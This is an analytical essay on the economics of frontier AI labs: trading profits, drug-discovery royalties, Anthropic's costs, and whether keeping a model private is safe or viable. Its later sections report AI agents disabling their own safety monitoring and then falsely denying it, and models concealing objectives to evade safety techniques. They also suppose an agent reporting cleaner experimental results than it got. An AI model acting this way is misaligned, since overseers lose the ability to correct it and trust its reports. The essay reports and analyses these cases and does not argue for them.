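DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, became famous for costing less than $6 million to train. According to the company's technical report, training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says in the report that this covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out staff and the price of buying the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for about eight weeks.

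In early 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers, some of them shared with High-Flyer, had cost about $1.6 billion in total. This is an outsider's estimate and could be well off. Trading looks like an ample source of funds if only the V3 run is counted, since it cost less than 1% of High-Flyer's estimated revenue for 2025, but the servers would have taken more than two years of revenue at that level.

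### Turning to outside investors

DeepSeek had no outside investors for almost three years. In June 2026 it raised around 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang himself, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The new investors accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, 虎嗅网 reports, so Liang kept control. In October DeepSeek completed another round, raising $15 billion, nearly twice its original target, according to *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (TechNode, 2026). Together the two rounds come to more than 30 times High-Flyer's estimated revenue for 2025, so although trading got DeepSeek started, it could not have paid for growth on this scale.

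DeepSeek also sells access to its models, but it does not seem to depend on the income. In March 2025 it calculated that it would take in about $562,000 a day if every user paid the full price of its best model, but said its actual revenue was much lower, partly because its app was free. It cannot charge much more because it publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so other companies can run the same models and sell access to them.

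DeepSeek is only a partial precedent for a lab that earns its money from an unreleased model. The money came from High-Flyer's private trading systems, while DeepSeek earned little from its language models and released them free to anyone with the computers to run them. High-Flyer's role was closer to Alphabet's at Isomorphic, as a rich parent company able to wait for profits.

The income of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, is also unsteady. All nine High-Flyer products with published results lost more than 20% in July 2026, which left eight of them down for the year (李, 2026, *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%*). Most of the losses came from the fall in the market rather than from High-Flyer's trading models. One main index of Chinese shares fell by nearly 20% that month, and in 2024 High-Flyer had closed its market-neutral funds, which offset general rises and falls in share prices.

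How far a fund beats its index is a better test of its predictions, and those margins were also poor in 2026. Chinese quantitative funds that try to beat the CSI 500 index beat it by only 0.85 percentage points in the first seven months, compared with an average of 8.9 points over the previous eight years, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek创始人量化基金7月暴跌超20%* (2026). 虎嗅网 attributes this partly to funds having similar strategies, which led them all to sell at once.

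### What limits a trading model's profits

Medallion, a fund run by the US firm Renaissance Technologies, probably has the best long-term record in the industry. It averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. Renaissance has kept the fund closed to outsiders since about 2005 and pays out the profits every year instead of letting the fund grow. Quant Enthusiasts (2026), a newsletter, puts its size at around $10 billion, which at the average return would earn $6.6 billion a year before fees. Renaissance's larger funds, which take outsiders' money, have performed less well, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020).

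Renaissance keeps Medallion small because a fund's own orders move the price. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, estimates this effect with a common rule:

extra cost = daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Suppose a share typically moves by 2% a day, investors trade $1 billion of it daily, and a model correctly expects a rise of 0.3%. A $10 million order raises the fund's purchase price by 0.2%, which leaves a gain of 0.1%, or $10,000, the most any order size can earn. An order for $22.5 million would raise the price by the full 0.3% and earn nothing.

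The same rule makes a better model very valuable. If the model finds a rise of 0.6%, the best order is $40 million and the profit is $80,000, so doubling the advantage multiplies the profit by eight. A lab whose model was far ahead of everyone else's could make large profits for a while.

Other traders would then see the price rise as the lab bought and infer that somebody expected good news, even without knowing why. Some would find the same pattern in the public data. Once enough of them traded on it, the price would move before the lab had finished buying.

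Market makers can earn more than Medallion. Jane Street, the best known of them, stands ready to buy or sell thousands of securities and earns the small gap between its two prices. It needs good predictions because it loses money whenever it sells just before a rise. Its trading revenue was $39.6 billion in 2025 (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*) and $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The quarterly figure is nearly as much as Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. None of the sellers of drugs, materials or algorithms has earned close to what Jane Street does.

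The 2025 figure includes gains on long-term investments as well as profits from predicting prices. Jane Street was an early investor in Anthropic, so part of the total may reflect the rising value of a lab that sells model access. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, partly through its stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI companies.

### Language models as traders

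High-Flyer and Renaissance made their fortunes with specialised models, and published tests give little reason to think a general language model can simply replace them.

Wang let six models, from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, trade 56 large US shares in a rising market, a falling one and a crash. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, the return left after subtracting what the portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the market and to popular types of share. Those exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. The two models tested without news headlines earned as much as they did with them.

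Wang also found two reasons why earlier tests may have overstated the models' performance. The first is that models can remember share movements from their training data. When GPT-5.6 Luna was given no data, its guesses about how shares had moved in 2022 had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements, but only 0.25 for the period after its training data ended. The second is careless dating of news. A simple rule for trading on company announcements earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, because some headlines had come out after the market closed. With the correct times, it lost 0.07% per trade.

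Results with real money are no better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days, and a later group that traded mostly with simulated money. Neither group could predict which way prices would go, and the later one lost money. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that a simulated account gained 34.5% in under six months, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The account had a larger fall along the way than the fund did, and it ran on fixed fallback rules, so its gain is little evidence that language models can trade profitably.

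Models do better at forecasting events. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) found that six models did about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. But matching the market does not make money. If a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents, a trader whose model puts the chance at 60% has no reason to buy or sell.

A model can profit only where the price is wrong. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a market on January rainfall in Dallas whose prices implied that more than 3 inches of rain was more likely than more than 2, which is impossible. The model detected the contradiction and gave the prices less weight. I doubt that many mistakes this obvious last in markets large enough to matter to a frontier lab.

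These tests may understate what a private model could do. They used models that other traders could use too, and anyone who found a profitable method would have good reason not to publish it. A lab could also have its model design small, fast prediction systems like High-Flyer's rather than pick shares.

Still, success in mathematics does not carry over easily to trading. A computer can check a proof at once, while a trading strategy may need years of results before anyone can tell skill from luck. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its return above cash divided by how much its returns vary. Bloomberg gives a ratio of 2.8 for a High-Flyer manager who ranked first among the top Chinese quantitative funds in 2025. In Wang's tests, the margin of error on a run's ratio was typically almost 2 in either direction.

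### Capital and the law

A lab would also need $25 billion of its own money to make $5 billion a year from trading at a return of 20% above cash. If it managed other people's money on the terms Li assumed for High-Flyer, it would collect about 5% of assets (the 1% fee plus a fifth of the 20% gain), so it would need $100 billion to make the same amount, ten times the size of Medallion. Its advantage would probably shrink long before it reached that size.

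Borrowing lets a lab trade with less of its own money but makes a bad month more dangerous. In July 2026 Situational Awareness had to hand much of its share portfolio to the investment firm Citadel after its lenders demanded more cash. A lab in that position could lose the money it had set aside for its next training run.

Trading on a model's analysis of public information is generally legal. US insider-trading law mainly forbids trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty of trust. A lab that sells access to its model receives a lot of such information, for example when a finance department uses the model to edit its results announcement a week before publication. The lab could not trade on that information, and might have to show that its trading system had never received it. A lab with no customers would avoid most of this problem, so trading fits a private model better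 than a public one.

Rules against market manipulation are harder for an automated trader to follow. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading programs trained by trial and error in simulated markets could learn to compete less with one another, without communicating or being told to. A lab might not notice if its model learned something similar.

Regulators can also object to strategies that a firm considers normal. In July 2025 India's regulator temporarily barred Jane Street from trading, accusing it of pushing up an index of bank shares early in the day and profiting from options when the index fell. The regulator put the unlawful gains at about $567 million. Jane Street denies manipulating the market.

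### Who pays for the profits

A new medicine can benefit both its maker and its patients, but a trading profit often comes at someone else's expense. If a fund buys a share for $100 an hour before it rises to $103, the seller misses out on the $3.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can make its owner a fortune without benefiting society. A trader who learns a day early that the wheat harvest has failed can get rich, but the trade doesn't produce any more wheat. If farmers had known before planting, they could have grown something else, which would have helped everyone. Trading does have some public benefits, since market makers make it cheaper to buy and sell, and more accurate prices help money reach the companies that can use it best. But a fund that is right an hour before everyone else adds little to either of these benefits.

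Hirshleifer also pointed out that inventors could trade on the effects of their own inventions. Eli Whitney earned little from his patent on the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, but he could have speculated in land suitable for growing it. Similarly, a lab that discovered a cheap replacement for platinum catalysts could bet on a lower platinum price and then publish the recipe for free. US law would generally allow this, since the information would be the lab's own. Such trading would give a lab some income from discoveries it cannot patent, but only if they affect the price of something people trade, which a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not.

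## Whether discovery revenue could pay for frontier training

Few sellers of discoveries have received large sums, and the largest took more than a decade to arrive. The table measures the wait for payment from the start of work on the discovery, so a payment on signing counts as a wait of zero.

| Seller | What it sells | Who owns the result | Years to first payment | Largest sum received | Who pays for failure |
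|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | Molecule designs | The partner develops the drug, and Isomorphic keeps a claim on sales | 0 | $45 million from Eli Lilly (largest disclosed) | Isomorphic's investors, then the partner |
| Recursion | Maps of cells, molecule designs | The partner, with royalties to Recursion | 0 | $216 million in total from Roche and Genentech | Recursion's investors, then the partner |
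| Insilico | Preclinical drug candidates | Eli Lilly, under an exclusive licence | Not disclosed | $115 million upfront | Insilico's investors, then Lilly |
| AbCellera | COVID-19 antibodies | Eli Lilly, under licence | Under 1 | $443 million of royalties in 2022 | Mostly Lilly, which ran the trials |
| Nimbus | A psoriasis pill that had passed phase 2 | Takeda, outright | 11 | $4 billion | Nimbus's investors, then Takeda |
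| Orbital | A coolant | Orbital | Not yet on sale | Nothing yet | Orbital's investors |
| Stanford (PageRank) | A patented algorithm | Stanford, which licensed it to Google | About 6 | $336 million | Google's investors |
| Google (AlphaEvolve) | Nothing, as it uses the algorithms itself | Google | Under 1 | Savings of perhaps $150 million to $640 million a year | Google |
| OpenAI and Anthropic (proofs) | Nothing | Nobody | None | Nothing | The labs |
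| Goodfire and Prima Mente | Nothing yet from the Alzheimer's finding | Not disclosed | None so far | Nothing for the finding | Both companies' investors |
| High-Flyer | Nothing, as it trades on its predictions | High-Flyer, as a secret | Under 1 | Perhaps $700 million of fees in 2025 | Mostly its clients |

The $4 billion that Takeda paid would cover about five weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing. Drug companies have paid far less when they paid early in a drug's development, and AbCellera's quick royalties depended on the pandemic.

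### What a frontier lab spends

The best public information on a frontier lab's costs is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, and in an amendment the company filed a week later.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $8.1 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.7 billion |
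| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.6 billion |

The 2025 figures come from Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Those for the first half of 2026 come from EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, and those for the third quarter come from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), *Anthropic, Amended*. The third-quarter revenue is slightly higher than the $16.8 billion that Anthropic first gave investors.

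*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports the filing's estimate that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of the year. That leaves roughly $6 billion for research and development, a rate of $12 billion a year. If the split was the same in the third quarter, that rate had risen to about $26 billion a year.

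A lab that served no customers would save the other third. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on serving customers and earned $16.3 billion in revenue from it, so a lab like it would give up more than five dollars of revenue for each dollar it saved. The lab would also need some of that computing to search for discoveries, and it would still have to pay its researchers. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter, including $1.1 billion in shares, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

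Research and development covers much more than the final training run of each model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI and colleagues, estimated that the chips and energy for GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million. It found that the cost of the largest runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Even a $1 billion run would be a small part of Anthropic's current spending on research and development. The rest goes on smaller experiments, failed runs and models that the lab never releases.

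OpenAI has published less about its costs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of over $40 billion by August 2026. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling every year, while Anthropic's is quadrupling.

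Anthropic has already committed to much larger bills. The amended filing puts its future commitments at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Earlier press figures were lower, such as the $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less firm, because one side can end the contract or because a supplier still needs financing, a site or a permit. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

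### Ten billion dollars a year from royalties

A round $10 billion a year is slightly less than Anthropic's research computing cost at its first-half rate. A lab that licensed its drug candidates at the start of trials for a 5% royalty, with each approved drug selling $1 billion a year for ten years, would need:

- $10 billion ÷ 5% = $200 billion of drug sales a year
- $200 billion ÷ $1 billion = 200 drugs on the market at once
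- 200 drugs ÷ 10 years = 20 approvals a year
- 20 approvals ÷ 8% = 250 candidates entering trials every year

The FDA's main drug centre approved 50 new drugs in 2024, so one lab would have to supply the equivalent of 40% of them. The world spends roughly $1.7 trillion a year on medicines at list prices, and the lab's discoveries would account for about 12% of that. AbCellera took more than a decade to get 13 molecules into human trials.

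Assuming $1 billion per drug is generous, because most approved drugs never sell that much. But the calculation leaves out upfront and milestone payments, and a lab with a good record could ask for a higher royalty. At 10%, it would need half as many drugs.

Owning the drugs reduces the number needed much further. In the earlier example, the owner of a drug kept about half of its sales after manufacturing, marketing and tax. Trials of the next drugs, including the failures, would take roughly another 15% of sales, leaving a margin of 35%. The lab could then earn $10 billion from about $29 billion of sales. That would require 29 drugs on the market, three approvals a year and about 36 candidates entering trials.

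Eli Lilly sold about that much in 2022, when it had around 39,000 employees. So a lab could in principle fund $10 billion of training by becoming a drug company the size of Lilly. Before its first drug was approved, it would have to spend around $27 billion on trials at today's prices, on top of the cost of training.

The real bill is larger than $10 billion:

| Yearly bill | Drug sales needed at a 5% royalty | Approvals a year | Candidates entering trials a year | Sales needed if the lab owns the drugs |
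|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $200 billion | 20 | 250 | $29 billion |
| $26 billion (research computing at the third-quarter rate) | $520 billion | 52 | 650 | $74 billion |
| $47 billion (two thirds of the payments due by September 2027) | $940 billion | 94 | 1,175 | $134 billion |

At the third-quarter rate, a lab that relied on royalties would need more approvals than the FDA now grants to the whole industry. To pay the following year's bill, it would need a royalty on more than half of the world's spending on medicines. The last row is a rough estimate because some of the $69.8 billion is not for computing and Anthropic may sign more contracts before September.

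### Twenty years to break even

These sums are for a lab that already has a full set of drugs on the market. A new lab would have to pay for training long before it had those drugs to sell.

Suppose a lab starts in January 2027, spending $10 billion a year on training and sending 250 drug candidates a year into trials from the first day, which would require very productive chemists. At the average pace, the first drugs reach the market in the middle of 2037. Each year's 20 approvals then add $1 billion to the lab's yearly royalties, which reach $10 billion only around 2047. By then the lab has spent about $205 billion on training and collected about $55 billion in royalties, so outside funders have had to cover the remaining $150 billion.

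The lab would not then start to repay that money either, because each year's $10 billion of royalties would pay for that year's training. To satisfy investors, each year's candidates would have to be worth as much as that year's training costs. The 5% royalty in the earlier example is worth $9.5 million per candidate, so 250 candidates are worth about $2.4 billion. To reach $10 billion, the lab would need about 1,050 candidates a year, leading to 84 approvals.

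All this assumes that the cost of frontier training stays at $10 billion. If it grew by 20% a year, far more slowly than it is growing now, it would reach about $60 billion by 2037. The lab would then be using royalties on molecules from its 2027 model to pay for a much larger model.

### Who could cover the gap

Investors have already advanced sums this large to an AI lab. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by mid-2026, $110.8 billion of it in the first half of that year, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

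Anthropic's investors could see demand growing each year. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, as Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*. It spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. A lab that sold only discoveries would have little comparable evidence for investors until its first phase 2 results, about six years after the trials began. Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion on the promise of future discoveries, which would pay for about ten weeks of Anthropic's computing.

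Suppliers also help finance Anthropic. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults, Dina reports. Broadcom would presumably want much better terms from a lab whose lease payments depended on clinical trials.

Computing contracts are a poor match for uncertain income. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes billions for computing while its customers can leave at any time. If Anthropic uses less of Google's computing than it agreed to, it has to pay Google the difference. A discovery lab would have the same fixed payments, and a single failed trial could remove a large part of its expected income.

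A lab could raise money sooner by selling its future royalties. Starting around 2000, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a US charity, invested about $150 million in a company's search for drugs. In 2014, two years after the first of the drugs was approved, the foundation sold its royalties to the investment firm Royalty Pharma for $3.3 billion. This is one of the best returns anyone has made from funding drug discovery, but it took about 14 years. A buyer who took on the risk at the start of trials would pay much less, perhaps the $9.5 million in the earlier example for a 5% royalty on one candidate.

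Upfront payments arrive soonest. At the $11.5 million average that Contreras cites, a lab would need about 870 licences a year to raise $10 billion, nearly as many as some industry databases collect over two decades. Even at $240 million, the largest upfront payment in the same study, it would need 42 a year. A candidate that earned both an average upfront payment and a 5% royalty would be worth about $21 million at the start of trials, so the lab would need about 480 candidates a year. Milestone payments would reduce that number, though Recursion and Exscientia had collected only about 2% of their possible total by the time they merged.

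### How it could work

A single drug can earn far more than the average. Eli Lilly sold about $36 billion of tirzepatide, its diabetes and obesity drug, in 2025. At a 35% margin, such a drug would earn a lab that owned it nearly $13 billion a year, enough to cover the $10 billion on its own. A lab whose model was unusually good at choosing targets might find more than one. At a 5% royalty, though, the same drug would earn the lab $1.8 billion, so the lab would need to have kept most of the rights and paid for the trials.

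If AI doubled the success rate and shortened development as much as the Novartis chief executive expects, a 5% royalty on one candidate would be worth about $28 million. The lab could then cover each year's $10 billion with about 350 candidates, a third as many as before. Those candidates would still lead to about 56 approvals a year, more than today's drug industry could accommodate.

Besides drugs, the lab could sell catalysts, license battery materials and use its own algorithms to save on computing. But the catalyst in the earlier example earns $50 million a year, and the lab would need 200 like it to earn $10 billion a year. Trading strategies are the only discoveries that already earn enough, as they do for Jane Street, and they require a lot of capital.

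The most practical way to close the gap may be to spend less. A lab without customers has nobody asking for a new model every few months, so it could train one large model every few years and use it in between. It could also copy methods that others publish, saving much of the cost of experiments. With a budget of $1 billion a year, it would need 20 drugs on the market at a 5% royalty, with two approvals and 25 candidates entering trials each year. If it owned its drugs, it would need only three on the market.

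That is a plausible business, though a hard one, and the lab would still have to wait ten years. Rivals would release better models while the lab was still using its old one, and any drug company could rent them. The lab would therefore need an advantage other than having the best model, such as private experimental data or a model that specialises in one field, as Isomorphic's does.

### More candidates than hospitals can test

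A model could probably supply the candidates, but testing them in people is much harder to expand. If the industry gets fifty approvals a year at an 8% success rate, it sends about 625 candidates into trials each year. One lab's 250 would increase that total by 40%, and 1,050 would nearly triple it.

The average candidate costs about $130 million in trials at today's prices, including those that drop out early. Testing 250 candidates a year would therefore cost the lab's partners about $33 billion annually. Merck's total research and development spending, among the highest in the industry, was $17.9 billion in 2024.

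More money would not solve the problem quickly. New trials need patients with the right disease and experienced doctors, and several companies testing drugs for the same rare cancer compete for the same people. AI might free some capacity by speeding up enrolment.

If places in clinical trials stay scarce, drug companies will choose among a growing number of drug candidates and won't need to pay as much for any of them.

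### What happens to the price

Hepatitis C shows how quickly competing drugs can reduce one another's sales. In December 2013 the US company Gilead launched Sovaldi, a pill that cured most patients, at a list price of $84,000 for a 12-week course. Gilead sold $19.1 billion of hepatitis C drugs in 2015. AbbVie and Merck launched their own cures, and by 2017 AbbVie was charging $26,400 for an eight-week course. Gilead's hepatitis C sales fell to $3.7 billion in 2018, partly because of this competition and partly because earlier cures had left fewer patients to treat.

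A lab that produced 20 valuable drugs a year would face this problem repeatedly, and its new drugs would sometimes compete with its earlier ones. Health insurers and governments would also resist adding $200 billion to their bills, and could use each new drug to bargain down the price of the previous one.

Sellers of model access face falling prices too. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan. Its revenue still grew about 47%, because customers used its models much more. Cheaper drugs can also reach more patients, but only up to the number of people with the disease, a limit with no close equivalent in software.

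A discovery may be worth far more to society than it earns its inventor. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created, with most of the rest going to consumers. Companies probably keep a larger share of a drug's value while its patent lasts. At Nordhaus's average, a lab would have to create about $450 billion of value a year to earn $10 billion.

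### Competing with labs that sell access

OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month. If two labs can also find the same drug target, a lab that sells model access can charge less for the resulting molecule than one that sells only discoveries. Access customers have already paid for its model, so it needs to recover only the extra cost of the search and the laboratory work.

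A lab that keeps its model private and sells discoveries would also compete with the customers of labs that sell access. Thousands of companies can use a rival's model to look for molecules, and many know more than the lab about a particular disease. To find what they all miss, the lab would have to keep its model well ahead of the ones they use. That would mean matching rivals that raise their computing budgets three- or fourfold a year, while its own income depended on drug candidates it had designed a decade earlier.

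Competition could easily push the royalty on an untested molecule down from 5% to 2%. A lab that relied on discoveries for its revenue would then need $500 billion of drug sales to raise its $10 billion. A rival with $17 billion in quarterly revenue could accept the same 2% as extra income.

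## Whether the model would stay private, and what that would protect against

Even if a lab could pay for its training from discoveries alone, keeping the model private would mean giving up the income from model access. At Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026, that income exceeded the computing cost of serving customers by more than $26 billion a year. The lab would gain from secrecy only if selling access would make it lose discoveries worth even more.

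A lab that sells access to its model would lose some discoveries to customers, because anyone with the same model can look for the same things. If a private model would find $2 billion of discoveries a year, and customers would get to half of them first, selling access would cost the lab $1 billion a year. The lab should sell access if that would bring in more than it loses, as it almost certainly would for a general frontier model. Isomorphic has few possible customers for access, so it has more reason to keep its model private.

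### What pulls a lab towards release

A lab that keeps its model private gives up the immediate revenue from selling access, while a drug takes ten years to earn money. Outside users also find faults that the lab's staff miss and uses that the staff never thought of, which is partly why Google now offers AlphaEvolve to cloud customers. Scientists press for openness too, and it took them six months to get the code for AlphaFold 3, though only for non-commercial use.

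Investors are harder to resist, because they have paid for the model and can see what competitors earn by selling theirs. A lab's legal form gives it some protection. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will choose most of the board. People with that much control could refuse to release a model. They could also change their minds later, and after turning down billions they would be constantly tempted to.

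### What happened to Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best recent example of a lab holding back a model it could have sold. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The members included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that others would soon have similar capabilities, possibly including people who would not use them safely.

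Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but it committed $100 million in credits, so much of the early use was free. According to a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company had no plans to make the model generally available, but eventually wanted users to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale".

Anthropic reported that by the start of June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that it was adding about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, after the public had waited two months, it released Fable 5, a public version with guardrails against risky uses such as hacking (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, 2026).

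On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, an updated Mythos model, and Anthropic shut off all access to both (Kahn, 2026). Some early testers, including Cisco, kept the older preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Two weeks after the order, the government allowed more than 100 US companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). OpenAI gave a new model a limited release the same day (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after spending two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in what the commerce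 secretary called "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

By November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.2 is public, and its safeguards block or limit risky work. Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards, and vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use it. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 per million tokens for Mythos 5.2, about a third of the preview's price. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic restricts a few dangerous abilities and sells nearly everything else, including most of what a rival would need to look for the same discoveries.

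Keeping a model private does not put it out of a government's reach. The June order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, DW reports, so a lab that used its model only for research could have lost many of its researchers overnight under the same order.

### Misuse by outsiders

The clearest safety benefit of a private model is that strangers cannot use it to write malware or plan an attack with a pathogen. Public models have safeguards against this, but users keep finding ways around them. The lab can also record everything a private model does. Anthropic stores Mythos conversations for 30 days by default for monitoring, and Mowshowitz lists data retention among Fable's problems with customers.

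The benefit of keeping a model private lasts only until somebody else sells an equally capable one. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws and that OpenAI had stronger models coming.

Keeping a model private also limits which flaws defenders can find and fix. A lab can scan open-source software on its own, but a bank will not let a model it knows nothing about search its private code. Some of the 10,000 flaws were probably in code that only the partners could see. If criminals were about to get a similar model anyway, keeping Mythos entirely private would have left those flaws open to attack.

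### Copying by distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A company can distill a stronger model without having its weights by sending it many questions, recording the answers, and training its own model to answer in the same way.

Copying a model through its answers can be very cheap. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens at $25 per million, the answers cost about $800,000, compared with the billions Anthropic spends on research.

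In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

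Outsiders can't query a private model and train a copy on its answers. A competitor could still learn something from its published discoveries, for example by training on hundreds of AI-written proofs. But a finished proof leaves out the failed attempts, and a drug partner may see only a handful of molecules. A lab that fears being copied therefore has a good commercial reason to keep its model private, and that reason gets stronger as distillation improves.

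### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model, even if the lab never sold access to it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and breaking into the building. Foreign governments may be more tempted to steal a private model, because they have no other way to use it.

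A lab without customers is easier to defend, though. It does not need to put copies of its model in other companies' data centres, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It can also limit how much data leaves its network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the limit were a gigabyte a day, a hacker would need almost three years to copy it. That limit would hardly affect research, since even a computer-checked proof 17 million lines long is probably only about a gigabyte. A lab that serves millions of people has to send out far more than that every day, which makes a stolen copy easier to hide in the traffic.

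### Accidents inside the lab

Keeping a model private does not stop it from harming the lab that runs it, or from harming outsiders over the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two other cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied having done so.

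Anthropic warns investors about the same kind of failure. Its prospectus, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, says that misaligned behaviour in internal use could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". Anthropic also says there that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

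A discovery business could make this worse by giving the model more to do in the physical world. The model may control robots in a wet lab, order materials, and deal with outside laboratories, as Claude did for Mithril Medicine. An agent that pursues success too hard might also report cleaner results than an experiment produced, and the lab might not find out until patients had taken the drug. Far fewer people would be able to notice a problem than with a model that millions use.

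On the other hand, the lab has much less output to check. If it sends 250 drug candidates a year into trials, a team can spend weeks on each one, whereas a company with millions of users can have people read only a tiny fraction of what its model writes. The steps in between are harder to check. Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month for one partner, and nobody will study each of those. The version of microscope AI in which the model never acts avoids most of these accidents, but it has also earned the least.

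### Discoveries that are dangerous themselves

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, at a small US drug-discovery company, described changing their molecule-design model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it (*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*). In under six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be lethal, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more toxic. The team made none of them, but an outsider who obtained the list would not have needed the model to cause harm.

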